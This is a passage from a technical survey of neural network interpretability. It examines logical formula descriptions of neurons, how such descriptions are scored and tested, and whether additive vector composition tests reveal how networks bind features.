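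Longer formulas also made the descriptions more distinctive. With single concepts, only 42% of the labels belonged to just one neuron, and 15 neurons shared the label "pool table". With three concepts, 97% of the labels were unique, and with ten, every neuron had its own formula. Mu and Andreas interpret this as evidence that neurons are highly specialised. But with billions of possible formulas, two neurons with almost the same behaviour will usually get slightly different ones. For example, "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" count as different concepts, though the neurons they describe may behave in much the same way.

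NOT is also easy to misread as meaning that a concept suppresses the neuron. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Missing?* that in these formulas it only means that the neuron's mask and the concept's mask don't overlap. A neuron described as "water AND NOT blue" might respond to brown mud or white foam and be unaffected by blue. To show that blue suppresses the neuron, one would have to add blue to an image and see the activation fall. Hesse and colleagues show that networks can contain neurons that a concept suppresses. Such a neuron needs a negative connection from whatever detects that concept and a positive input from something else.

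### Neurons that fire for unrelated concepts

"Vineyard OR orchard" and "bookcase OR fire station" have the same logical form, and IoU doesn't separate them either, since it depends only on which pixels match. It takes knowledge of the world to decide that the first pair forms one concept and the second doesn't, which is why Mu and Andreas had to inspect the neurons themselves.

Most of the formulas consist mainly of ORs, as La Rosa and colleagues observe. A phrase like "green bicycle" corresponds to AND, whereas a neuron that fires for vineyards or orchards responds to either one and need not combine any properties. The results for the scene classifier are therefore better evidence that neurons respond to groups of things than that they combine concepts as a phrase does.

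The scoring rule favours ORs when the IoU is low. If a new concept doesn't overlap with the formula so far, adding it with OR raises the IoU whenever the concept's ratio of matching to non-matching pixels is higher than the current IoU. In the worked example, river had a ratio of 30 to 10, far above the IoU of 0.38. For a neuron with an IoU of 0.06, a concept with only 7 matching pixels for every 100 non-matching ones would raise the score. The neuron would fire on this concept about 13 times as often as on an average pixel, so the connection is probably real. But it would be silent on 93% of the concept's pixels, so calling it a detector for that concept would be an exaggeration.

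Mu and Andreas looked only at each neuron's strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues divided the activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and searched for a separate formula to describe each one. They counted a neuron as polysemantic unless the concepts in all five ranges were related. By this standard, about 85% of 128 neurons were polysemantic. Neuron 368, for example, responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

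The increase from 31% to 85% may be poor evidence about the weaker activations themselves, because a neuron now has five chances to fail instead of one. If 31% of neurons failed in each range and the ranges were independent, 84% would fail at least once. The ranges surely aren't independent, but the new criterion is also stricter because the five formulas must be related to each other. La Rosa and colleagues add that such judgements are subjective and that their numbers are only an indication.

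Neurons in language models are often mixed in the same way. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a random sample of 50 neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. The typical neuron was active in several unrelated contexts, and the neurons were clearly harder to interpret than 50 features found by a sparse autoencoder. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes mixed neurons partly to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons.

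If a neuron responds to unrelated concepts because of superposition, a formula with many ORs may describe the neuron accurately and still be a poor guide to the network's concepts. "Bookcase OR fire station" would list two features that happen to share a neuron, and the network could tell them apart by the other neurons active at the same time. Because one description is often not enough, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects texts that strongly activate a neuron or feature, groups them by meaning and labels each group. The resulting set of labels is much like a formula with ORs, but it is in ordinary language and doesn't rely on a fixed list of concepts.

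It can also be useful to study neurons in groups. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a language model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. They also found small sets of neurons that encoded single steps of reasoning, such as getting from a city to the state it is in. They could change the model's answer by changing the activity of these sets.

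### Shortcuts in a language network

Mu and Andreas also applied their method to natural language inference, the task of determining whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or does neither. They used a simple network, trained on 570,000 sentence pairs, that processes each sentence in both directions and compares the resulting vectors.

Mu and Andreas analysed the 1,024 neurons in the last layer before the answer, using 10,000 new sentence pairs. The IoU here counts sentence pairs instead of pixels. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation was above zero, and left out neurons that fired on fewer than 500 pairs. The concepts included the 2,000 most common words and the parts of speech, each in either the premise or the hypothesis. Four more concepts recorded how many words the two sentences share. They also added an operator, NEIGHBORS, which stands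 for any of the five words closest in meaning to a given word.

Many neurons followed simple rules about words. The table gives simplified versions of some of the formulas, along with the answer each neuron favours, based on its weights to the three possible answers.

| Neuron | Fires mainly when | IoU | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 870 | "Man" is in the premise but not in the hypothesis | 0.123 | Contradiction |
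| 15 | "Eating", "sitting" or "sleeping" is in the hypothesis | 0.239 | Contradiction |
| 39 | "Nobody" is in the hypothesis | 0.465 | Contradiction |
| 99 | The sentences share more than 75% of their words | 0.118 | Implication |

These rules are shortcuts. They often give the right answer on this dataset, where "sleeping" and "nobody" are the two words most strongly associated with contradiction, but they don't require the network to work out what the sentences mean. Two sentences can share nearly all their words and still contradict each other, as "the dog chased the man" and "the man chased the dog" do. Researchers already knew that such networks relied on shortcuts, and Mu and Andreas showed that some of these shortcuts correspond to individual neurons.

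The formula for neuron 473 is less informative, even though its IoU of 0.586 is higher than any in the table. It mostly requires that the premise contain a noun and that the hypothesis not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Nearly any pair of sentences would satisfy it, and Mu and Andreas list the neuron's function as unclear.

### Interpretable neurons and accuracy

For each neuron in both networks, Mu and Andreas measured how often the network was correct on the inputs that made the neuron fire. The correlation between this accuracy and the neuron's IoU was 0.31 in the scene classifier. It was −0.60 in the language network, which means that network tended to make more mistakes when its more interpretable neurons were active.

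Mu and Andreas explain the difference by the concepts available in each case. For images, the concepts were objects, parts and scenes labelled by people, and many of these help to identify a place, as a bathtub helps to identify a bathroom. For sentences, the concepts were words, parts of speech and word overlap, and no short formula made of these can capture whether one sentence implies another. A neuron that such a formula describes well is probably relying on a shortcut. In line with this explanation, the positive correlation for images grew stronger with longer formulas, while the negative one for sentences was clearest with short formulas. Mu and Andreas conclude that whether interpretability is good or bad for accuracy depends on the concepts used in the search.

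This seems plausible, but the correlations don't show that the neurons affected accuracy. If bathrooms are easy to recognise and also full of objects that Broden labels well, neurons that fire in bathrooms will have a high IoU and the model will be accurate when they fire, whatever they contribute to the answer. Neurons in the language network also differ in how often they fire. A neuron that fires on most pairs can get a high IoU from a very general formula, as neuron 473 does, while one that rarely fires may do so mainly on easy pairs. One could separate these explanations by switching off each neuron and measuring the change in accuracy on the same inputs.

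### Changing the input

Mu and Andreas used their formulas to predict mistakes. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the answer "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole changed the network's answer to "grotto". In the language network, they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", and the network wrongly answered "contradiction". These are selected examples, but they show that a formula can reveal a weakness that would be hard to guess. The blue water also fooled several other image networks, which don't contain that neuron. Mu and Andreas suspect that the cause is a bias in the training images, so the example is better evidence about what such networks learn than about the role of one neuron.

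Formulas can fit much more closely in small networks with simple inputs. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks with three layers of 64 neurons that had learned to play two games. In one, the network lands a spacecraft using eight numbers, such as its height, speed and whether each leg touches the ground. One neuron matched "left leg AND right leg" with an IoU of 0.984. Unlike most of the formulas for images, this one joins two concepts with AND. In the other game, blackjack, one neuron matched the concept that the player's cards totaled 17 to 21 with an IoU of 0.92.

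These scores are high partly because the concepts cover everything the network receives, whereas Broden's labels cover only part of what is in a photograph. Wider networks played equally well, but their neurons matched the formulas less closely. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to knowledge being spread over more neurons.

They also tested the formulas by changing the game state. When they lowered the player's total in blackjack from 20 to 14, the neuron for high totals switched off and the network took another card. But any good player would take another card at 14, so this doesn't show that the neuron caused the decision. A better test would keep the cards the same and switch off only the neuron.

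## How far can logical descriptions of neurons be trusted?

A formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" describes when a neuron fires. The search that produces it can miss better formulas, is limited to a fixed list of concepts and usually uses only the neuron's strongest activations. Researchers have partial remedies for these problems. It is harder to use the formula to explain how the network computes the neuron's activity, because the search doesn't examine the earlier layers.

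### Formulas that beam search misses

Beam search can drop a useful concept too early. Suppose a neuron fires only on white tables. Most white things aren't tables and most tables aren't white, so "white" and "table" may both score badly and drop out before the search can try "white AND table".

La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. It relies on being able to limit a formula's IoU without comparing all the pixels. They write the score as

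$$\text{IoU} = \frac{I^U + I^C}{|N| + E^U + E^C},$$

where $|N|$ is the number of pixels on which the neuron fires. $I$ counts the formula's pixels where the neuron fires, and $E$ counts those where it is silent. The superscript $U$ marks pixels with exactly one label and $C$ marks pixels with several. For pixels with one label, the counts for a combined formula follow from those of its concepts, since OR adds them and AND removes them all. For pixels with several labels, the counts depend on how far the concepts overlap, so the search can calculate only an upper and a lower limit.

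Suppose a neuron fires on 100 pixels. "White" covers 40 of those pixels and 50 others, and "table" covers 30 of the neuron's pixels and 20 others. Every pixel has several labels, so "white" and "table" may overlap. "White OR table" therefore covers between 40 and 70 of the neuron's pixels and between 50 and 70 others. Its IoU is at least 40/170, or 0.24, and at most 70/150, or 0.47. If another formula is certain to score 0.5, "white OR table" can't be the best.

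The algorithm also calculates limits on the scores a formula could reach if more concepts were added. It always extends the formula with the highest upper limit and discards any formula whose upper limit is below the best guaranteed score. Because the upper limits are never too low, it can't discard the best formula. On Broden, with up to three concepts, it took about 96 minutes per neuron for ResNet-18. Ordinary beam search took 99 minutes, and La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that checking every formula would take about 400 million hours.

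The table compares the results of the two searches. The mean IoUs cover only the neurons for which the formulas differed.

| Network | Neurons with different formulas | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The percentages include ties, where the two formulas connect the same concepts differently but have the same IoU. Without ties, the figure for DenseNet would be about 28%. Beam search therefore often returns the wrong formula, but the right one fits only slightly better.

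Formulas with the same IoU can still give a reader different impressions of a neuron. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no picture of a ball pit in a dining room, so nothing supports this. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but avoids the problem. A guarantee of the highest IoU doesn't rule out the misleading formula, so it's worth checking that the combination excluded by a NOT occurs in the data before relying on it.

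"Optimal" also applies only to formulas built by adding one concept at a time. Even with a limit of four concepts, the search can't produce "(white AND table) OR (blue AND chair)", because that requires joining two finished pairs.

### Concepts without labels

The list of concepts is a more serious restriction, because no search can return a concept that has no label, such as the vertical rails in the earlier example.

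La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user choose any concepts. They use CAT-Seg, a model that assigns each pixel of an image to the best-fitting word in a given list. The user can supply separate lists, for example of objects and colours, so that the same pixel can count as both "bird" and "red". Beam search then compares the neuron's masks with these model-made masks instead of human-made ones.

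They first tested the method on a scene classifier, using photographs that people had already labelled and the same concept names. For the strongest activations, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with the human ones. Using the model's masks didn't lower the score, but the two sets of formulas shared only 56% of their concepts in this range.

Some of the differences are harmless, such as "CD player" in one formula and "video player" in the other. Some are mistakes by the model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. In other cases the neuron seemed to respond to a visual pattern that neither set of masks covered, so each search returned a different object with that pattern. The exact name of a concept therefore deserves little weight, since another set of masks might have produced a different one.

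The method is most useful where no suitable human labels exist. La Rosa and Gilpin studied a network that identifies bird species. With the labelled scene photographs, some of its neurons appeared to detect pool tables (IoU 0.33) and cars (0.22), though the network's task involves neither. These scores probably reflect how the network responds to images unlike its training images. With bird photographs and a list of species, colours and body parts, the mean IoU for the strongest activations was 0.077, compared with 0.052 for the scene photographs.

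In a study, 100 participants rated the bird concepts as far more relevant to the task, at 4.30 out of 5 against 1.51. This is unsurprising, because a concept's relevance to birds doesn't depend on what the neuron does. The participants' ratings of whether the concepts appeared in the regions that activated the neuron were much closer, at 3.32 and 3.17.

Users can also revise the list after seeing the results. One neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, but its best formula contained "trade name" and "brand name". Adding concepts for shops gave a formula with a higher IoU. La Rosa and Gilpin argue that such changes keep the description faithful, because the search will reject a suggested concept that fits worse. However, someone who tries enough suggestions will eventually find one that fits these images by chance, so the revised formula needs a test on new images.

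### Weaker activations

La Rosa and colleagues used K-means, which groups similar values, to divide a neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, and then described each range separately. The table gives the results for a scene classifier. "Default formulas" are formulas like "black OR blue OR grey", which the search also returned for untrained networks.

| Activation range | Mean IoU | Default formulas |
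|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The range with the highest IoU has the least informative formulas. Large masks overlap even when they are unrelated. If a range covered a third of all pixels and a formula covered a random half of them, their IoU would be 0.25. IoUs from different ranges are therefore not comparable, and a high IoU doesn't by itself show that the neuron has learned a concept.

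Stronger activations tended to go with more specific concepts. Neuron 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. La Rosa and colleagues also noticed that weaker activations often surround the object that produces the strongest ones, so they match things like buildings and sky. Part of this pattern may come from the method, because the activation maps are much smaller than the images, and enlarging them blends neighbouring values, which gives every strong patch a rim of weaker activation. For the weaker activations, the search would then describe whatever lies next to the object.

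Preliminary experiments by La Rosa and colleagues suggest that the network uses several of the ranges in its decisions. A formula that accurately describes the top 0.5% of activations may therefore still leave out activity that affects the answer.

### Longer formulas and chance matches

Mu and Andreas obtained a higher mean IoU by allowing formulas of up to ten concepts instead of one. The best possible score can't fall when the limit rises, because the single concepts remain available. So the increase alone is not evidence that neurons combine concepts.

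Longer formulas can raise the IoU even of a neuron that fires at random. Suppose the neuron fires on 5 of 1,000 images, and 200 concepts each occur in 10 random images. On average, about ten concepts will occur in exactly one of those five images. Each of these has an IoU of 1/14, or 0.071. Joining three of them with OR can cover three of the five images and raise the IoU to 3/32, or 0.094. Real image collections are much larger, which makes chance matches less likely, but the search also covers many more concepts. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so counting millions of pixels overstates how much data there is.

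Testing the chosen formula on new images would reveal that the neuron is random, because the formula's IoU would drop from 0.094 to about 0.004 on average. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) recommends using separate data to find a description and to evaluate it.

Another control, similar to shuffling the labels for TRE, is to pair each image with the neuron's mask from a different image and repeat the whole search. If the real masks don't give a clearly higher IoU than the shuffled ones at the same maximum formula length, the formula is no better than chance.

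An untrained network is a more demanding control because its neurons still respond to the image without having learned anything. La Rosa and colleagues used untrained networks to identify the default formulas. One could also compare how much the IoU rises with formula length in trained and untrained networks. Only the difference between the two increases would be evidence that the trained network had learned something.

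### Scoring descriptions on generated images

CoSy, a method from Kopf and colleagues, tests a neuron's description on new images that a text-to-image model generates from it. CoSy compares the neuron's response to these images with its response to ordinary photographs, using two scores. The AUC is the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more than an ordinary photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. The mean activation difference is the gap between the average responses, measured in standard deviations of the response to ordinary photographs.

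The method works well on output neurons, whose correct description is known because each stands for one class. Across four networks, the correct class name had an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while random class names averaged between 0.44 and 0.49.

Kopf and colleagues then scored three description methods on neurons near the end of six networks. INVERT, which uses labelled concepts, had mean AUCs between 0.73 and 0.96. CLIP-Dissect, which chooses from a list of about 20,000 words, scored between 0.78 and 0.95. MILAN, which writes its own descriptions, scored only 0.44 to 0.65, probably in part because descriptions like "white areas" or "similar patterns" are too vague for an image model to use well. In an experiment on ResNet-18, earlier layers generally had lower scores.

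We can learn little about logical formulas from these results, because Kopf and colleagues limited INVERT, which can build formulas, to one concept per description and didn't score Mu and Andreas's method. INVERT also chooses its descriptions by their AUC on labelled images, which may give it an advantage when descriptions are scored by AUC.

Oikarinen and colleagues found a further problem when they checked 18 ways of scoring descriptions. In one test, they randomly removed half of the inputs that a correct description covers, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In a second test, they added random inputs until the description covered twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. The table shows the share of neurons for which the score fell noticeably, averaged over several vision and language settings.

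| Score | Description too narrow | Description too broad |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation with activation | 99% | 100% |
| Share of firing inputs that fit the description | 99% | 0% |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 53% | 100% |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% |

Both of CoSy's scores often fail to detect a description that is too narrow. If a neuron fires for vineyards and orchards, pictures generated from "vineyard" alone will activate it strongly, so the full formula, "vineyard OR orchard", scores no higher. CoSy could still help check a long OR formula if the researcher generated pictures for each concept separately. A concept whose pictures didn't activate the neuron would then be a candidate for removal.

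The problem in the third row of the table affects an older check, the human ratings in Network Dissection. These ratings measure only what share of the inputs that strongly activate a neuron fit its description, so raters would accept "animal" for a neuron that fires only for dogs and cats.

IoU passed both tests, so it is a reasonable way to compare descriptions of the same neuron. But passing doesn't show that an IoU of 0.08 is a good fit, and a search using IoU can still find descriptions that match by chance. On neurons with known concepts, correlation identified the right descriptions more reliably than IoU did. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this is because IoU requires a threshold, which discards information about how strongly the neuron fires.

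### From firing to computation

A description can match a neuron's activity perfectly and still be wrong about which inputs the neuron uses. In the spacecraft-landing network, the neuron that matched "left leg AND right leg" might combine the two leg sensors, or it might use height and speed, because both legs normally touch the ground only when the craft is low and slow. A researcher could test this by switching off the left leg's signal, keeping the other seven inputs the same and checking whether the neuron stopped firing.

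La Rosa and colleagues tried a similar intervention, called label masking, on images. They hid everything in an image except the pixels covered by the formula, then used cosine similarity to compare the neuron's activations before and after. A neuron whose activations depended only on those pixels would score close to 1. The average was 0.62 for single concepts and 0.57 for formulas of three concepts, so the longer formulas were no better at isolating what the neuron depends on.

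The comparison somewhat favors single concepts over formulas because many of the single concepts were scenes. A scene label covers the whole image, so masking hides nothing. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall strength of the activation, so the score would stay at 1 even if hiding the background halved the neuron's activation everywhere. Even a perfect score would show only which parts of the image matter, not what the network computes from them.

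The difference is especially important for formulas with OR. "Vineyard OR orchard OR corn field" might describe a neuron that detects rows of plants, or one that combines three separate signals. Testing the neuron on new images can provide a first clue. If it detects rows of plants, it should also fire for a tea plantation, which is not in the formula, but not for a close-up of grapes in a vineyard.

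To test the computation itself, a researcher has to intervene in an earlier layer. They would look for one direction in that layer's activation space that distinguishes vineyards from other scenes, and another that distinguishes orchards. The two directions will probably overlap, so the part they share needs its own test. The researcher would then remove the shared part and the two separate parts one at a time, by replacing the activation along each with its average, and measure how the neuron responds to vineyard and orchard images each time.

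- If removing the shared part greatly weakens both responses and removing the separate parts does little, the neuron relies on something that vineyards and orchards have in common.
- If removing the vineyard part weakens only the response to vineyards, and likewise for orchards, the neuron collects separate signals, as the OR suggests.
- If none of these changes has more effect than removing a random direction of similar size, the neuron gets its information in some other way, and the formula describes only a correlation.

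For a formula with AND, removing either signal should be enough to silence the neuron.

A neuron that collects separate signals may still serve a single purpose, because later layers receive the same number whichever signal produced it. Switching the neuron off and recording which answers change can test this. If a neuron for vineyards and orchards supports the answer "farm" in both cases, treating the two as one concept makes sense. But if a neuron for bookcases and fire stations supports "library" on some images and "fire station" on others, no formula for that neuron alone will explain how the network tells them apart.

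## Is adding vectors the right test?

TRE works with any composition function, but researchers usually choose addition. Addition has no parameters of its own, so it can't memorise a lookup table, and the best fit can be found with standard algebra. It also matches a popular hypothesis about how networks store information. But a network can combine parts by a strict rule other than addition, and an additive test may then give the same result as it would for noise.

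### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a layer's activation vector is a weighted sum of feature vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it as

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 for feature $i$ and $a_i$ is the strength of that feature in the current input. Two further assumptions usually go with it. Only a few of the $a_i$ are non-zero for any one input, and the feature vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. One can then estimate each strength with a dot product, $a_i \approx x \cdot v_i$. If $x = 3v_1 + 2v_2$ and $v_1 \cdot v_2 = 0.1$, for example, the estimate of $a_1$ is 3.2 instead of 3. Accepting small errors like this allows a network to have more features than dimensions.

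Without the extra assumptions, the hypothesis would hold for every network, because any vector is a weighted sum of the coordinate axes. Even with them, it doesn't specify which properties are features. If a network had one direction for green squares and an unrelated one for blue squares, the hypothesis could still hold, but the network would fail an additive test with colours and shapes as parts. The test therefore checks both the hypothesis and a second claim, that the network's features are the parts the researcher named.

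### What a sum loses

For a single object, addition loses no information if one of the parts is known. Subtracting the vector for "square" from the vector for a green square leaves the vector for "green". Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, call this kind of addition sum binding and point out that it scales badly to several objects.

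This is the binding problem described earlier. According to Greff and colleagues, Rosenblatt pointed out a simple form of it in 1961. Let green be (1, 0), blue (0, 1), square (2, 1) and triangle (1, 3). A green square is then (3, 1) and a blue triangle is (1, 4), which add up to (4, 5). A green triangle, (2, 3), and a blue square, (2, 2), also add up to (4, 5), so subtracting "square" from the total no longer gives the square's colour.

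Wattenberg and Viégas group the proposed repairs into three families, which use matrices, tensor products and references between tokens.

### A matrix for each object

One repair, which Andreas's two-matrix rule for messages also uses, multiplies each object's vector by its own matrix before adding. If $x$ is the first object and $y$ the second, the scene is

$$r = Ax + By.$$

Suppose $A$ leaves a vector unchanged and $B$ swaps its two numbers. The green square and blue triangle now give (3, 1) + (4, 1) = (7, 2), while the green triangle and blue square give (2, 3) + (2, 2) = (4, 5), so the two scenes have different vectors.

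The matrices have to distinguish the objects. Using $A$ for colours and $B$ for shapes would not help, because both scenes would still be $A(\text{green} + \text{blue}) + B(\text{square} + \text{triangle})$. Using one matrix $M$ for both objects would not help either, since $M(\text{green} + \text{square}) + M(\text{blue} + \text{triangle})$ is $M$ times the sum of all four parts, which is the same for both scenes. A single matrix can mark depth, however. In *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015), the vector for a phrase like "the smart Brazilian girl" is a sum of word vectors multiplied by $M$. To check whether "girl" is in the phrase, one multiplies the vector for "girl" by $M$ and takes the dot product with the phrase vector.

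Separate matrices also record the order of the objects. If the blue triangle comes first, the scene is (1, 4) + (1, 3) = (2, 7) instead of (7, 2). Recording order suits sentences better than pictures, where neither object comes first.

This code is still additive if the researcher labels the parts differently. Multiplying out gives

$$r = A\,\text{green} + A\,\text{square} + B\,\text{blue} + B\,\text{triangle},$$

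so an additive model with "green in the first object" and "green in the second object" as separate parts fits exactly. A model with a single part for "green" predicts the same vector for both scenes and fails. Separate parts make the test less strict. Ten colours and ten shapes now need 40 vectors instead of 20, and a good fit no longer shows that the network represents green in a similar way in both places. To show that, one would have to find a single matrix that turns every first-object vector into its second-object counterpart.

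Wattenberg and Viégas call pairs such as $v$ and $Av$ "echo features". They conjecture that these could explain why the best direction for detecting a property is sometimes not the best one for controlling it. If a layer stores the current word's toxicity along $v$ and the previous word's along $Av$, a classifier might detect toxicity from $Av$ alone, but removing $Av$ would leave the current word's toxicity in place.

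### Tensor products

The tensor products described earlier can also bind a colour directly to a shape. With simpler vectors, where green and square are both (1, 0) and blue and triangle are both (0, 1), the two scenes are

$$\text{green} \otimes \text{square} + \text{blue} \otimes \text{triangle} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{green} \otimes \text{triangle} + \text{blue} \otimes \text{square} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

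Multiplying the first grid by the vector for "square" gives (1, 0), which is green. The same calculation on the second grid gives blue.

This rule is linear in each part. With the shape fixed, adding two colour vectors adds the results, and the same holds for shapes with the colour fixed. But the rule is not additive. As lists of four numbers, the green square is (1, 0, 0, 0), the green triangle (0, 1, 0, 0), the blue square (0, 0, 1, 0) and the blue triangle (0, 0, 0, 1). The best additive model leaves one third of their variance unexplained, exactly the average for random vectors in a grid this small. With 25 colours and 25 shapes coded the same way, it leaves 92% unexplained, again the average for random vectors. So an additive test doesn't distinguish this perfectly regular code from random vectors.

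Multiplication can also pass an additive test. Suppose each colour and each shape contributes either 9 or 11, and the network multiplies the two. The four results are 81, 99, 99 and 121, and an additive model explains 99.5% of their variance. Because 9 and 11 differ little relative to their average, the product is close to a sum of separate colour and shape effects. A good additive fit is therefore weak evidence that a network adds, particularly if its vectors share a large common component.

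A researcher who suspects that the representations combine colour and shape through a tensor product can fit a bilinear rule, in which each number of the result is a weighted sum of products of a colour number and a shape number. The part vectors need a length limit, because if each of 25 colours and 25 shapes has a vector of 25 numbers, the rule can give each of the 625 pairs an arbitrary vector and becomes a lookup table. If each part vector has only five numbers, the rule has 25 full-length vectors to fit, plus 250 numbers for the parts. An additive model has 49 full-length vectors. For representations with 300 numbers, that makes 7,750 adjustable numbers for the bilinear rule and 14,700 for addition, so the richer rule isn't necessarily more flexible.

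The practical drawback is size, since binding two vectors of 300 numbers produces 90,000 numbers. Circular convolution keeps the original length by summing the products in groups, which loses information. For (1, 2) and (3, 4), the four products are 3, 4, 6 and 8, and the convolution is (3 + 8, 4 + 6) = (11, 10). Hiratani and Sompolinsky calculate that for one pair of long random vectors, the recovered part has a squared error of half the part's variance. They found a rule that lowers this to a fifth, though with many pairs random weights did about as well.

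In a 2024 review, Wattenberg and Viégas found mixed evidence that trained networks bind in this way. They cite mostly negative results for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and some positive signs in recurrent networks, where the tensor product decompositions described earlier fitted well.

### References between tokens

A transformer has a separate vector for every token, so a single vector doesn't have to hold the whole scene. The vector for one word could include a pointer to the position of another. Or the vectors for two words that belong together could contain the same identifier, as matching database records do.

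Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found identifiers of this kind in the Pythia and LLaMA models. They told a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters, for example, that Alice lives in the French capital and Bob in the Thai capital, and asked which city each of them lives in. They proposed that the activation for a country $a$ in pair $k$ is

$$\Gamma(a, k) = f(a) + b(k),$$

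where $f(a)$ depends only on the country and $b(k)$ only on the pair. To test this, they estimated the difference between the two identifier vectors by averaging over many statements. They then added it to the activation of the first country and subtracted it from that of the second. If the proposal is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original statements.

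| Identifiers swapped | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping either set reversed nearly all the answers, and swapping both restored them. When Feng and Steinhardt used random vectors instead, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or above. This is strong evidence that the model adds identity and binding at each token and uses the result to answer. The evidence comes from simple statements and models from 2023, and they found another task where the model binds differently.

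Addition at each token doesn't make the sentence a bag of words. But a researcher who reduces the sentence to one vector by averaging its tokens can turn it into one. With identifiers $k_1$ and $k_2$, the tokens for a green square and a blue triangle add up to

$$(\text{green} + k_1) + (\text{square} + k_1) + (\text{blue} + k_2) + (\text{triangle} + k_2),$$

and exchanging "square" and "triangle" leaves this total unchanged. An additive model would fit the average perfectly because averaging had removed the binding. In a real transformer, tokens also take in information from their neighbours, so some of the binding would probably survive.

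### Additive tests on sentences, users and words

Guo and colleagues applied the same additive procedure to three kinds of data. Each item had a vector from a trained model and a row of 0s and 1s marking its attributes.

They began with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the attributes and the weighted sum of the vector's numbers that correlate most strongly, then finds further such pairs. The method has so many weights to adjust that some correlation will appear by chance, so they repeated the analysis with shuffled attribute rows. The real pairings gave higher correlations in every case they tested. For film viewers, the leading correlations were about three times those for shuffled data and grew by a factor of about 1.5 between the 5th and the 300th round of training.

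This step tests only whether a linear rule can recover the attributes from the vector, not whether the vector is a sum of contributions from the attributes. The tensor product code for the four single objects passes the test perfectly, because its first two numbers add up to 1 for every green object and to 0 for every blue one.

The next step, leave-one-out reconstruction, does test addition. Guo and colleagues left out one item, fitted a vector for each attribute to the rest, added the vectors for the missing item's attributes, and compared the sum with that item's true vector. They reported cosine similarity and Hits@5, the share of items whose true vector was among the five closest to the sum.

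The sentences were 2,458 requests to a digital assistant, such as "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" That request has the labels location, theatre name and genre. There are 47 labels in total, which appear in 90 combinations. The vectors came from SBERT (a small sentence encoder), an OpenAI embedding model and Llama 2. "Gap closed" is the improvement in cosine similarity over shuffled labels, as a share of the largest possible improvement.

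| Model | Cosine, real | Cosine, shuffled | Gap closed | Hits@5, real | Hits@5, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

Guo and colleagues describe Llama's improvement over shuffled labels as less substantial than the other models'. That is true of the raw difference and of Hits@5, but Llama closes a larger share of the available gap in cosine similarity.

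All these figures are for averages, not individual sentences. Before the reconstruction, Guo and colleagues averaged the vectors of all sentences with the same combination of labels, about 27 per combination. The labels name kinds of information, not their content, so a request for an adventure film in Newark and one for a comedy in another town can have the same labels. Averaging removes such differences, which an additive model of the labels cannot explain. Suppose 60% of the variance between sentences lies within combinations, and the additive model explains 80% of the variance between the averages. The model then explains only 32% of the variance between sentences. Averaging is reasonable for studying how labels combine, but the scores don't show how much of a sentence's vector is additive.

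It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the trained models. Guo and colleagues ran the same test on versions of BERT saved during training.

| Training steps | Cosine, real | Cosine, shuffled | Gap closed | Hits@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 20,000 | 0.879 | 0.772 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 40,000 | 0.877 | 0.772 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 0.920 | 0.832 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
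| 1,000,000 | 0.955 | 0.915 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

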